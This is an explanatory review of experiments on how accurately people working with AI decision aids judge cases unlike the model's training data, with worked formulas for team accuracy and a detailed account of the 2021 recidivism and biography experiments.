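# Experimental evidence on human-AI team accuracy for out-of-distribution cases

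## In-distribution and out-of-distribution cases, and how team accuracy is measured

Suppose a judge deciding whether to release a 20-year-old defendant before trial consults a computer model that predicts whether he will break the terms of release. The model learned only from records of defendants aged 25 and over, but it returns a prediction for him in the same form as for anyone else. Such a model is a decision aid, an AI system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Most experiments that score people separately on cases like and unlike the model's training data appeared between 2021 and 2024, and used small predictive models much simpler than the language models of 2026. The example of the young defendant comes from an early experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan,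 2021), which recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to stand in for the judge.

### Training data, test data and the random split

A predictive model learns from training data, which consists of past cases with known outcomes. Its accuracy on those cases is a poor measure of its quality, because it may have learned quirks that don't recur in new cases. Developers therefore test it on cases it didn't train on, called held-out test data. They usually choose these with a random split, which divides the dataset into training and test cases at random. The two sets then have about the same mix of ages, offences and places, so general patterns in the training data are likely to hold in the test data too.

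Liu and colleagues describe the random split as a best-case scenario for the AI, one that leaves people little to correct. Earlier experiments had mostly found that an AI aid made people more accurate but that they seldom beat the aid alone, and the researchers suspected that the random split was part of the reason. In actual use, people commonly have to deal with data from unknown distributions and contexts that the system has not seen, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!*. The accuracy figure that comes with a model still usually rests on held-out data, and it influences people. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reported experiments in which laypeople's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed.

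An in-distribution case comes from the same population as the training data. An out-of-distribution case, or shifted case, comes from a different population. The 20-year-old is a shifted case for a model trained only on data from older defendants.

### What counts as a shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases people use it on. Sometimes the new cases come from a source missing from the training data, such as another hospital. Sometimes the training data include every group but in different proportions, so a model with good average accuracy can do badly on a small group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications that cover both kinds of shift. In one, a model that detects tumours on tissue slides scored 93.2% on unseen slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from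 a new hospital.

The best-studied kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the model's inputs, *P(x)*, changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer, *P(y|x)*, stays the same. The inputs *x* might be age and prior arrests, or the pixels of a photograph. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

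Accuracy can fall even when the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that this happens because many models are too simple for the relation they describe, so they fit it well only for some inputs. For example, if the risk of a missed court date drops steeply between 18 and 25 and slowly after that, a straight line fitted to people over 25 will follow their data closely but put a 20-year-old's risk much too low. A model of the right form, with enough data, would avoid this error.

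Experimenters have created shifts in several ways:

- They hold out a range of one attribute, as Liu and colleagues did with the defendants' age and, in a task about professions, with the length of a biography.
- They present values outside the training range, which *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of how people adjust numerical predictions, calls outliers, with "fringeliers" as its name for values just past the edge.
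- They corrupt images, as Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did by adding blur, snow and frost to photographs.
- They apply a model to another community's text, as Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, did when they ran a detector of toxic comments, with Wikipedia comments as its training data, on comments from Reddit.

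Holding out an age range changes only the inputs, since the experimenter selects by age and not by outcome. Moving from Wikipedia to Reddit may also change the correct answer for the same sentence, because communities differ in what they tolerate, so the shift need not be a covariate shift. The detector's F1 score fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the detector catches. Lai and colleagues also tried a version of the detector on a live Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

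A drop in accuracy on new cases does not by itself show that a shift caused it, because the new cases may be harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are hard for any model to pick out, even one trained on many of them. Keeping the test images fixed and varying the training data separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the images. A model trained with some North American fields scored 63.3% on the North American images, and a model trained without them scored 49.6%. Both models were tested on the same images, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. The tumour figures above have no such control, and neither does a split by age, where young defendants may be less predictable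 whatever data the model was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues instead sorted both their clean and their corrupted images into easy and hard ones, counting an image as harder when the model gave less probability to the correct label. They could then compare hard clean images with hard corrupted ones. Images that are hard for the model may be easy for a person, and in those cases a person could help.

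The shifts in this literature were also selected for lowering the AI's accuracy. Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts did not lower accuracy appreciably, Zhang and colleagues tried 15 kinds of corruption and kept the five that hurt their model most, and Liu and colleagues looked for the split that gave the widest gap in the AI's accuracy. This is sensible for an experiment, because a shift without consequences would give people nothing to notice, but it means the results concern harmful shifts. If a shift left the AI as accurate as before, a person who became warier of it would do worse.

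### Counting agreement

After a person sees the aid's prediction and answers, each case falls into one of four cells. This layout comes from Liu and colleagues, who use "overtrust" and "undertrust" for what other researchers call "overreliance" and "underreliance".

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | Appropriate agreement | Overreliance |
| Person disagrees | Underreliance | Appropriate disagreement |

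Agreement is the share of cases in the top row, where the person's final answer matches the AI's. An override is a case in the bottom row in which the person saw the AI's answer. When there are only two possible answers, the person is correct only in the appropriate agreement and appropriate disagreement cells, so the team's accuracy is the share of cases in those two cells combined.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an example on 122 low-confidence items. Among participants with the aid, 77.0% adopted the model's suggestion when it was correct and 61.0% did when it was incorrect. Those who rejected an incorrect suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

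Overall agreement with an aid can fall when cases shift, even if the person is no better at spotting its errors. For example, a person might accept 90% of an aid's right answers and half of its wrong ones on every kind of case. If the aid is right on 80 of 100 familiar cases, the person agrees with it on 72 of those and on 10 of the others, or 82 in all. If it is right on only 60 of 100 shifted cases, the person agrees with it on 54 of those and on 20 of the others, or 74 in all. Because overall agreement drops by eight points with no change in how the person treats right or wrong answers, agreement with each has to be scored separately.

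Papers also use different denominators to measure overreliance. In the shifted half of the example, the person accepted 20 of the aid's 40 wrong answers. As Liu and colleagues word their definition, overreliance is a share of all cases, here 20%. As a share of the aid's wrong answers, it is 50%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's. If the person had already reached the same wrong answer as the aid in 12 of the 40 cases, 28 cases remain, and switching to the AI's answer in 8 of them gives about 29%. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so comparing papers requires checking their denominators first.

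Experimenters use the narrower count because agreement can be coincidence. A person who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the aid. To detect reliance, experimenters ask for an answer, show the AI's, then allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this sequence in 20, though they had searched specifically for studies of appropriate reliance. The sequence yields the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis stress that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the reliance was justified, because neither takes account of who was right.

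Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the correct answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports both for an art task with nonexperts and a dermatology task with professionals. Average relative self-reliance was .666 in art and .851 in dermatology, while average relative AI reliance was .306 in art and .100 in dermatology. The professionals resisted bad advice better but made less use of good advice, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Within the art task, participants who were more accurate when the advice was misleading tended to be less accurate when it was correct (a correlation of −.419). Some of their resistance may have been a general disregard for the AI's advice, which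 would look like good judgement in a test that used only bad advice.

### Three baselines

Team accuracy is the accuracy of a person working with an AI aid, and it can be compared with three baselines. The first is the AI alone. The team's accuracy minus the AI's on the same cases is the accuracy gain, which shows whether the person adds anything to the aid. The second baseline is the unaided human, a person doing the same task without the aid, and this comparison shows whether the aid helps the person. The third and strictest is the more accurate of the first two, and a team that beats it has achieved complementary performance.

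An MIT Sloan article on the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* defines augmentation as a human-AI team outperforming the human alone, and synergy as the team outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone. In its example, people classifying bird images scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 90%. The team beat the AI by 17 points and the people by 9, so the synergy was 9 points, the gain over the better of the two.

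A distribution shift can change the accuracy of the AI and of the unaided human by different amounts. Suppose an AI aid is 75% accurate on familiar cases and 60% on shifted ones, an unaided human is 65% accurate on both, and the team is 72% accurate on familiar cases and 66% on shifted ones. The team's accuracy gain over the AI rises from −3 to +6 percentage points, and the team now shows complementary performance. But the team has become less accurate, and its advantage over the unaided human has shrunk from 7 points to 1. A paper that reports only the gain over the AI can therefore make a shift look beneficial.

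Liu and colleagues apply the idea of complementary performance only to tasks where an outside event determines the correct answer, such as whether a defendant appears in court. When people's own judgements set the correct answer, unaided people score 100% by definition, so no team can do better.

How hard it is for a team to beat the strictest baseline, the better of its two members, depends partly on what participants can learn. On average, the human-AI combinations in the meta-analysis did not beat it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Synergy was tentatively higher in the studies with such feedback, but those studies also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that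 vary the feedback directly.

Experiments on out-of-distribution cases need to test whether people override the AI more often than they do on in-distribution cases, and whether they override it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. They also need to test whether explanations help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and whether the team gains or loses accuracy relative to a specified baseline.

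## Theory: when a team can gain on shifted cases

Whether a team gains or loses on shifted cases is partly a matter of arithmetic. For a task with two possible answers, three quantities determine how accurate a person is when working with a decision aid:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.
- *g* is agreement when the AI is right, the share of its right answers that the person's final answer matches.
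- *o* is agreement when the AI is wrong, the share of its wrong answers that the person's final answer matches.

### Deriving team accuracy

On the share *a* of cases where the AI is right, the person is right by agreeing with it, which contributes *a·g*. On the remaining 1 − *a*, the person is right by disagreeing, because only one other answer exists. That contributes (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). Team accuracy *T* is the sum:

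*T* = *a·g* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy gives the accuracy gain:

*T* − *a* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) − *a*(1 − *g*)

The first term is the share of cases where the person corrects an AI error, and the second is the share where the person throws away a right answer. The team beats the AI only if the corrections outnumber the losses, which means:

(1 − *o*)/(1 − *g*) > *a*/(1 − *a*)

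The left side is the rate at which the person disagrees with wrong answers divided by the rate at which they disagree with right ones. The right side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. The person needs a ratio above 1.2 if the AI is 55% accurate, above 5.7 if it is 85% accurate, and above 19 if it is 95% accurate. Someone who disagrees equally often with right and wrong answers has a ratio of 1 and can beat only an AI that is less than 50% accurate.

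For questions with more than two options, 1 − *o* in the formula becomes the share of the AI's errors on which the person answers correctly.

### Two invented examples

If *g* and *o* stay the same while the AI's accuracy falls, the team's gain over the AI must rise. Each point of accuracy the AI loses lowers the team's accuracy by only *g* + *o* − 1 points, because the person was already correcting some of the AI's errors and rejecting some of its right answers.

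Suppose that people agree with 70% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, on familiar and shifted cases alike. These rates are invented, but Liu and colleagues measured the AI accuracies used here, 68.4% on familiar cases and 55.0% on shifted ones. In 100 familiar cases, people correct 12.6 errors and reject 20.5 right answers, so the team's gain over the AI alone is −7.9 points. In 100 shifted cases, they correct 18.0 errors and reject 16.5 right answers, so the gain is +1.5 points. The gain rises even though the team's accuracy falls from 60.5% to 56.5%, because the AI's accuracy falls further.

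A researcher can separate the effect of the AI's lower accuracy from a real change in behaviour by calculating what the gain on shifted cases would be if people behaved as they did on familiar cases. In the example, that gain is +1.5 points, up from −7.9 on familiar cases. If people had agreed with only 50% of the AI's wrong answers on shifted cases, the gain would have been +6.0 points. The AI's lower accuracy would still account for the rise from −7.9 to +1.5, and better rejection of wrong answers would account for the other 4.5 points.

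The second example, also invented, adds people who are right 65% of the time on all cases without the AI. When they use the AI, they agree with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy | Team minus AI | Team minus unaided human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81% | −4 points | +16 points |
| 65% | 69% | +4 points | +4 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points | −5 points |

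As the shift grows, the team's advantage over the unaided human shrinks and then reverses, while its deficit relative to the AI alone closes and becomes a large lead. A paper could correctly report either trend from the same data, depending on its baseline. In this example, the team outperforms both the AI and the unaided human only while the AI's accuracy is between about 58% and 75%, so a moderate shift would produce complementary performance and a severe one would remove it.

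The last column reverses because the aid makes the person agree more often with the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If the unaided person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person will agree with 65% of the AI's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. Seeing the AI's answers raises these figures to 90% and 70%. When the AI is 85% accurate, the extra agreement adds about 21 right answers per 100 cases and loses about 5. When the AI is 50% accurate, it adds 12.5 and loses 17.5.

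### Overlapping errors

In practice, a person's own knowledge limits how low *o* can go. Someone who would have reached the AI's wrong answer alone is unlikely to reject it when the AI suggests it. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 shifted cases and an unaided person is right on 65. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 14 cases, and a person who always knew whose answer to take would score 86. If both are wrong on 30 cases, that person would score only 70. The largest possible improvement over the unaided person falls from 21 points to 5, although neither accuracy has changed.

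A shift can increase or decrease the overlap between the AI's errors and people's errors, depending on why the AI got worse. A model trained without snowy photographs may fail on images that people find easy, so its errors would overlap less with theirs. If the new cases are harder for people too, the person and the AI may fail on the same ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the overlap between human and AI errors. It analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Across the datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases. It correctly disagreed with the person's own judgement in about 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in about 13%. By these averages, people's own judgements were wrong on about 27% of the cases the AI got right and 43%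 of the cases it got wrong, so the errors overlapped.

When their own judgement differed from the AI's, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates cover only disagreements, so they are not *g* and *o*, but they allow a rough estimate of both. If people never abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with, they would reject about 14 of the AI's right answers and correct about 10 of its errors in every 100 cases, leaving the team 3 or 4 points less accurate than the AI. This corresponds to a *g* of about 0.82 and an *o* of about 0.55. At those values, the team would overtake the AI only if the AI's accuracy fell below roughly 72%. The estimate averages over very different tasks, so it can't replace a measurement on any one of them.

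Berger and colleagues also tested a hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't rely on people judging advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations using the existing judgements, the tree beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. It was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The second person sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements but rejected a wrong AI in only 47%, because independent people often made the same mistakes as the AI. If those differences held on shifted cases, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%, but the researchers did not test this.

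Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if human and AI errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the more accurate of the two alone. They report that their predictions closely match human data on ImageNet-16H, a set of degraded photographs. However, the threshold in their approximate formula rises with accuracy, which would make a gain easier, while they also say that higher accuracy makes a gain harder. Shared errors do limit gains, but it would be unwise to use this threshold to decide whether a particular team can succeed.

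### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on the same information as the person's own judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example that shows how large this mistake can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their judgements are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI has only reread the doctor's X-ray and always flags what she flags, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

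Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into the value of the new information in it and the loss from using that information badly. Advice makes a person worse when the loss exceeds the value. Someone who combined their own judgment with the AI's advice perfectly could always ignore redundant advice, so the AI would never make them worse.

For a person who neglects the correlation entirely, the outcome depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In the model, where people estimate a number, any AI helps if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and the more the overlap grows, the more capable the AI must be to help. Above a still higher level of overlap, no AI, however capable, can produce a team that is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

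*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, applies the idea to tasks with two options. It adds trust, the weight a worker gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is the full weight the evidence deserves. If a worker neglects the overlap entirely, an AI that is too weak can do harm when the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust.

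Their formulas can be turned into accuracies. If a worker is 76% accurate alone, gives the AI full weight and already has nine tenths of its evidence, an AI that is less than about 74% accurate makes her worse than she would be alone. An AI that reaches about 77% would do better without her, and in the model no AI can be much more accurate than that when she already has so much of its evidence. The team beats both only when the AI's accuracy is between those two levels. If she already has three tenths of the AI's evidence, the AI never makes her worse, and the team beats both until the AI's accuracy reaches about 86%.

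Neither paper covers distribution shift, but a shift that lowers the AI's accuracy would move a team along this scale. With an overlap of nine tenths, an AI whose accuracy falls from 76% to 70% would go from helping the worker slightly to making her less accurate. Trusting the AI less would protect her somewhat. If she gave it half weight, it would make her less accurate only if its accuracy fell below about 71%, but she would also gain less from its good advice on familiar cases. A shift might change the overlap too, since Amin and colleagues treat it as a property of the domain and expect it to change if people start attending to different information.

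In this model, however, a worker with full trust and an overlap of nine tenths loses at most about one point of accuracy, compared with five points in the second invented example. The loss is small because the model assumes that the AI conveys its evidence at its true strength, so the worker gives a weak AI's advice little weight. But a small classifier may make a confident prediction on a shifted case that its evidence doesn't support. In the formulas, overstating the evidence has the same effect as excessive trust, so it increases the loss.

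Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. Those using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the model's own 88.4%, while those using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored about the same as Llama alone. Workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight its evidence warranted.

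The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not show how much of it the workers noticed. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. At the level of trust these workers showed, the theoretical model predicts harm only when the overlap is above about 0.86. Underreliance was therefore the larger problem in this experiment. Double-counting may matter more when a doctor and an AI look at the same scan. The analysis did not separate familiar questions from shifted ones.

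### Combining forecasts when the AI's quality is unknown

Amin, Kong and their colleagues assume that people know how capable the AI is and go wrong only in how they use it. On shifted cases, people may not know how capable it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who has her own estimate of some quantity and the AI's estimate. She knows how the two usually relate, because AI estimates are easy to collect, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's estimate follows the truth, because checking that requires outcomes, which are hard to obtain.

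If she knew the AI's quality, any information in its estimate beyond her own would let her improve. She doesn't, so Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure of improving for every AI quality she considers possible. One sufficient condition is that the AI's estimate has at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, and that its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. She can then take the part of the AI's estimate that her own doesn't predict and add a small multiple of it to her estimate, chosen to be safe for the worst AI in her range.

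If the errors do tend to go the same way, she can be sure of a gain only when

*γ* < *δ* × *v*

Here *γ* is the largest covariance between the two errors that she considers possible, *δ* is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her estimate that is noise. A more accurate person has a smaller *v*, so she can tolerate less shared error.

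Doubt about the AI's quality on new cases makes this condition harder to meet in two ways. It lowers *δ* directly. It also raises *γ*, because the person knows how closely the two estimates move together, and if the truth explains less of that common movement, shared error must explain more.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of forecasts. It was 0.216 for GPT-5-mini on 43 survey experiments from a programme called TESS, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, and 0.963 for GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about future events. The second figure needs some caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 before rescaling, about twice what a forecaster would score on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50%. Both correlations were positive, which is the unfavourable condition in the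 theory. The researchers tried 12 combinations of dataset and prompting strategy to make the AI's errors differ from people's. Only one, which told the model to take a deliberately contrary position on the TESS studies, produced a negative correlation, and the combined forecast improved slightly.

They also tested rules for combining human and AI forecasts on topics the rules were not fitted on. For each topic, they fitted fixed weights for the two forecasts using data from the other topics. They then compared this rule's errors on the topic with those of a rule fitted on other data from the same topic.

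The transferred rule had a higher error than the local one on 9 of 14 topics and a lower error on the other 5, though several differences were tiny. On survey experiments about immigration attitudes, its mean squared error was about six times as high (0.00294 against 0.00047). On studies of the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, it was about one and a half times as high. On ForecastBench questions about closing prices, it was about half as high (0.178 against 0.343), perhaps because the transferred rule had more data to learn from. The two rules learned from different amounts of data, which could affect the whole comparison.

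Before using a rule on a new topic, a team can check whether the human and AI forecasts still relate to each other in the usual way, without knowing any outcomes. Changes in that relation sometimes accompanied a change in performance on ForecastBench, but they didn't consistently predict problems on TESS. Among TESS topics, the relation changed most for studies of representation, where the transferred rule did slightly better than the local one.

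No people took advice in this test, so it doesn't show whether people notice a shift. It is relevant to a problem that would remain even if they followed a combination rule perfectly, because the right weights for one topic can be wrong for another. Byun and Wilder did not compare the transferred rule with the human forecasts alone, so the test also doesn't show how often the combination would still have been worth using.

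### The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues

The broadest evidence on team accuracy is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than the human alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

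The combination tended to beat both the human and the AI when the human was better alone, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. This fits the condition derived earlier, that a person has to be more selective in disagreeing with a more accurate AI.

A shift that pulls the AI below the unaided human doesn't necessarily turn a losing team into a winning one, as the second invented example shows. At an AI accuracy of 50%, the unaided human is 15 points better than the AI, yet the team does worse than the human because people still accept 70% of the AI's wrong answers. In the experiments where humans were better than the AI, they may also have been better at recognising its mistakes, or have learned during the task that it was weak. People who have learned to rely on an accurate AI may keep relying on it for shifted cases. The meta-analysis compared different experiments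 with one another, so it can't show what happens to the same people when their AI gets worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues analysed whether features of a study, such as the type of task and whether the AI explained its answers, changed the size of the effect. They did not code whether the test cases came from the same distribution as the AI's training data. If most of the experiments split their data randomly into training and test sets, as Liu and colleagues found was common in earlier work, the average effect mainly reflects cases similar to the training data.

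## The recidivism and biography experiments of 2021

Unlike the meta-analysis, Liu and colleagues' study tested the same people on both familiar and shifted cases. They describe it as a first attempt to build distribution shift into experiments on AI-assisted decisions. It had three tasks with 1,296 crowdworkers each, 3,888 in total.

### Tasks, classifiers and shifts

Two of the tasks concern recidivism, a defendant's return to crime after release. The ICPSR dataset, from the US Department of Justice, covers 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants predicted whether each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release by being arrested again or missing court. They saw seven attributes: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, earlier failures to appear and type of offence. The dataset includes only defendants whom a court had released, because the outcomes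 for the others are unknown, though judges must decide about them too.

The COMPAS dataset covers 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether each one reoffended within two years. The dataset is named after a commercial risk score, but Liu and colleagues trained their own model on the case records. The records count new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which uses the same data, accepts re-arrest as a measure of reoffending only with strong reservations.

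In the third task, BIOS, participants read a short biography from the web and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues picked these five from 29 professions because a classifier confused them with one another most. They expected laypeople to have better intuitions about professions than about defendants.

The AI in all three tasks was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives each input feature a weight and chooses an answer from the weighted sum. For BIOS, the features were single words, and word order was not used. Liu and colleagues chose a linear model partly because its weights are easier to explain than the workings of a deep network.

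To create out-of-distribution cases, the researchers sorted each dataset by one attribute, divided it into ten equal bins and held some bins out of training. They trained the ICPSR model on defendants aged 25 and over, so its out-of-distribution cases were defendants under 25. They trained the COMPAS model on defendants aged 26 and over, and the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters. They had also tried splitting by gender, but the AI's accuracy in and out of distribution then differed by only 1 point in ICPSR and 3 points in BIOS, too little to be useful.

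They then balanced the outcomes in the test data, so half of the defendants in every age bin had reoffended or broken their terms. Guessing therefore scores 50% on the recidivism tasks and 20% on BIOS, which makes accuracy easy to interpret. But balancing selects cases by outcome, so the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift. It also hides any real difference in risk between age groups. If young defendants do reoffend more often, a person or model that treats youth as a warning sign gains less accuracy here than it would in a real court.

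### Six conditions

For each task, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 216 people to each of six conditions, named for the help participants had during training and then while judging. Each participant completed a few training examples and then judged 10 in-distribution and 10 shifted cases, drawn at random from 180 of each kind.

| Condition | Training examples | While judging the 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
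| None/None | Two examples, no AI | No AI |
| Static/None | AI predictions with highlighted features | No AI |
| Interactive/None | The same, with inputs to edit | No AI |
| Static/Static | AI predictions with highlighted features | AI prediction with highlighted features |
| Interactive/Static | The same, with inputs to edit | AI prediction with highlighted features |
| Interactive/Interactive | The same, with inputs to edit | AI prediction with inputs to edit |

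Liu and colleagues call all six groups human-AI teams, but only three saw the AI's predictions while judging. The None/None group worked unaided. The Static/None and Interactive/None groups studied the AI's reasoning in training and then worked without it, because the researchers hoped people might learn enough from the AI to outperform it on their own.

The experiment had no condition in which people saw predictions without explanations, so it can compare two kinds of explanation but can't show what either adds to a prediction alone. Liu and colleagues refer readers to earlier work that compares predictions with and without explanations.

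### Accuracy

The table compares unaided people with the AI on the same cases.

| Task | Cases | Unaided people | AI | People minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Aged 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 points |
| ICPSR | Under 25 (shifted) | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | Aged 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Under 26 (shifted) | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS | 281 characters or more | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
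| BIOS | Under 281 characters (shifted) | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

The AI beat people on in-distribution cases in every condition of every task. The gap narrowed on out-of-distribution cases, but no group beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. In ICPSR, four of the six groups, including the unaided group, scored slightly above the AI on defendants under 25. In COMPAS, only the Interactive/None group scored above the AI. In BIOS, all six groups scored significantly below it.

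In ICPSR, the gap narrowed because the AI lost 13.4 points on the young defendants while unaided people lost 5.0. In BIOS, the AI lost 7.5 points on the short biographies and unaided people gained 4.9. These people saw no AI predictions, so the narrowing doesn't depend on anyone overriding one. By the arithmetic set out earlier, the gap also narrows for people who do see predictions, if they follow right and wrong ones as often as before.

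The article contradicts itself on COMPAS. The main text states that the gap narrowed significantly in all six conditions (p < 0.001), but a figure caption in the appendix excludes the unaided group. The first author's dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), also excludes it. The caption fits the data better, because the unaided gap narrowed by 3.9 points, only about twice the standard error expected from 2,160 judgements of each kind.

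The same rough calculation puts the uncertainty in a single group's accuracy gain on shifted cases at about 3 points in either direction. The results therefore rule out a large advantage over the AI on recidivism, but not one of a point or two.

The AI made people more accurate than they were unaided in only one task, BIOS. There, the three groups that saw predictions were significantly more accurate on long biographies than the three that didn't. The same was true on short biographies, except that Interactive/Static was not significantly more accurate than the unaided group. In ICPSR and COMPAS, accuracy didn't differ significantly between any two groups, on familiar or shifted cases. Most earlier studies had found more benefit from AI assistance.

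Overlap between people's answers and the AI's may explain why. On in-distribution cases in ICPSR, unaided participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about as often as with its right ones. Given the accuracies in the table, that implies they matched roughly 80% of its answers without seeing them. Two independent judges with the same accuracies would agree on only 54%. The people and the classifier presumably responded to the same few attributes, such as a long record of arrests, and so made many of the same mistakes.

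Advice that people already mostly agree with can't change their decisions much. If seeing the predictions had raised agreement by five percentage points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by less than 2 points on the older defendants and by half a point on the younger ones. The experiment was too small to detect either gain.

The overlap is also relevant to a hypothesis from Gagan Bansal and colleagues that teams can achieve complementary performance when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks partly to test it. On the young ICPSR defendants, the accuracy of people and the AI differed by less than a point, and still no team was significantly better than the AI. They conclude that similar accuracy is not enough. The person and the AI also have to make different mistakes, and the person has to know whose answer to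 take.

### Agreement with the AI's predictions

Liu and colleagues expected people to agree with the AI less on out-of-distribution cases, especially when it was wrong. The recidivism results broadly matched this expectation, with overall agreement about 10 points lower on young defendants. For biographies, overall agreement was higher on the short texts, usually by less than 2 points.

Liu, Lai and Tan describe overtrust, or agreement with wrong AI predictions, as a share of all cases, but their comparisons make sense only if each agreement rate is a share of the AI's right predictions or of its wrong ones. On the ICPSR data, for instance, they found that participants agreed with right predictions no more often than with wrong ones on in-distribution cases. If both rates were shares of all cases, agreement with right predictions would be far higher, because the AI was right 68% of the time.

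The next table shows the number of groups, out of three, in which agreement changed significantly on shifted cases. It separates the groups that saw the AI's predictions while judging from those that didn't.

| Task | Agreement with | Groups that did not see predictions | Groups that saw predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | All predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 3 |
| ICPSR | Right predictions | Lower in 2 | Lower in 3 |
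| ICPSR | Wrong predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 3 |
| COMPAS | All predictions | Lower in 3 | Lower in 1 |
| COMPAS | Right predictions | No change | No change |
| COMPAS | Wrong predictions | Lower in 2 | Lower in 1 |
| BIOS | All predictions | No change | Higher in 1 |
| BIOS | Right predictions | Higher in 3 | Higher in 2 |
| BIOS | Wrong predictions | Lower in 1 | No change |

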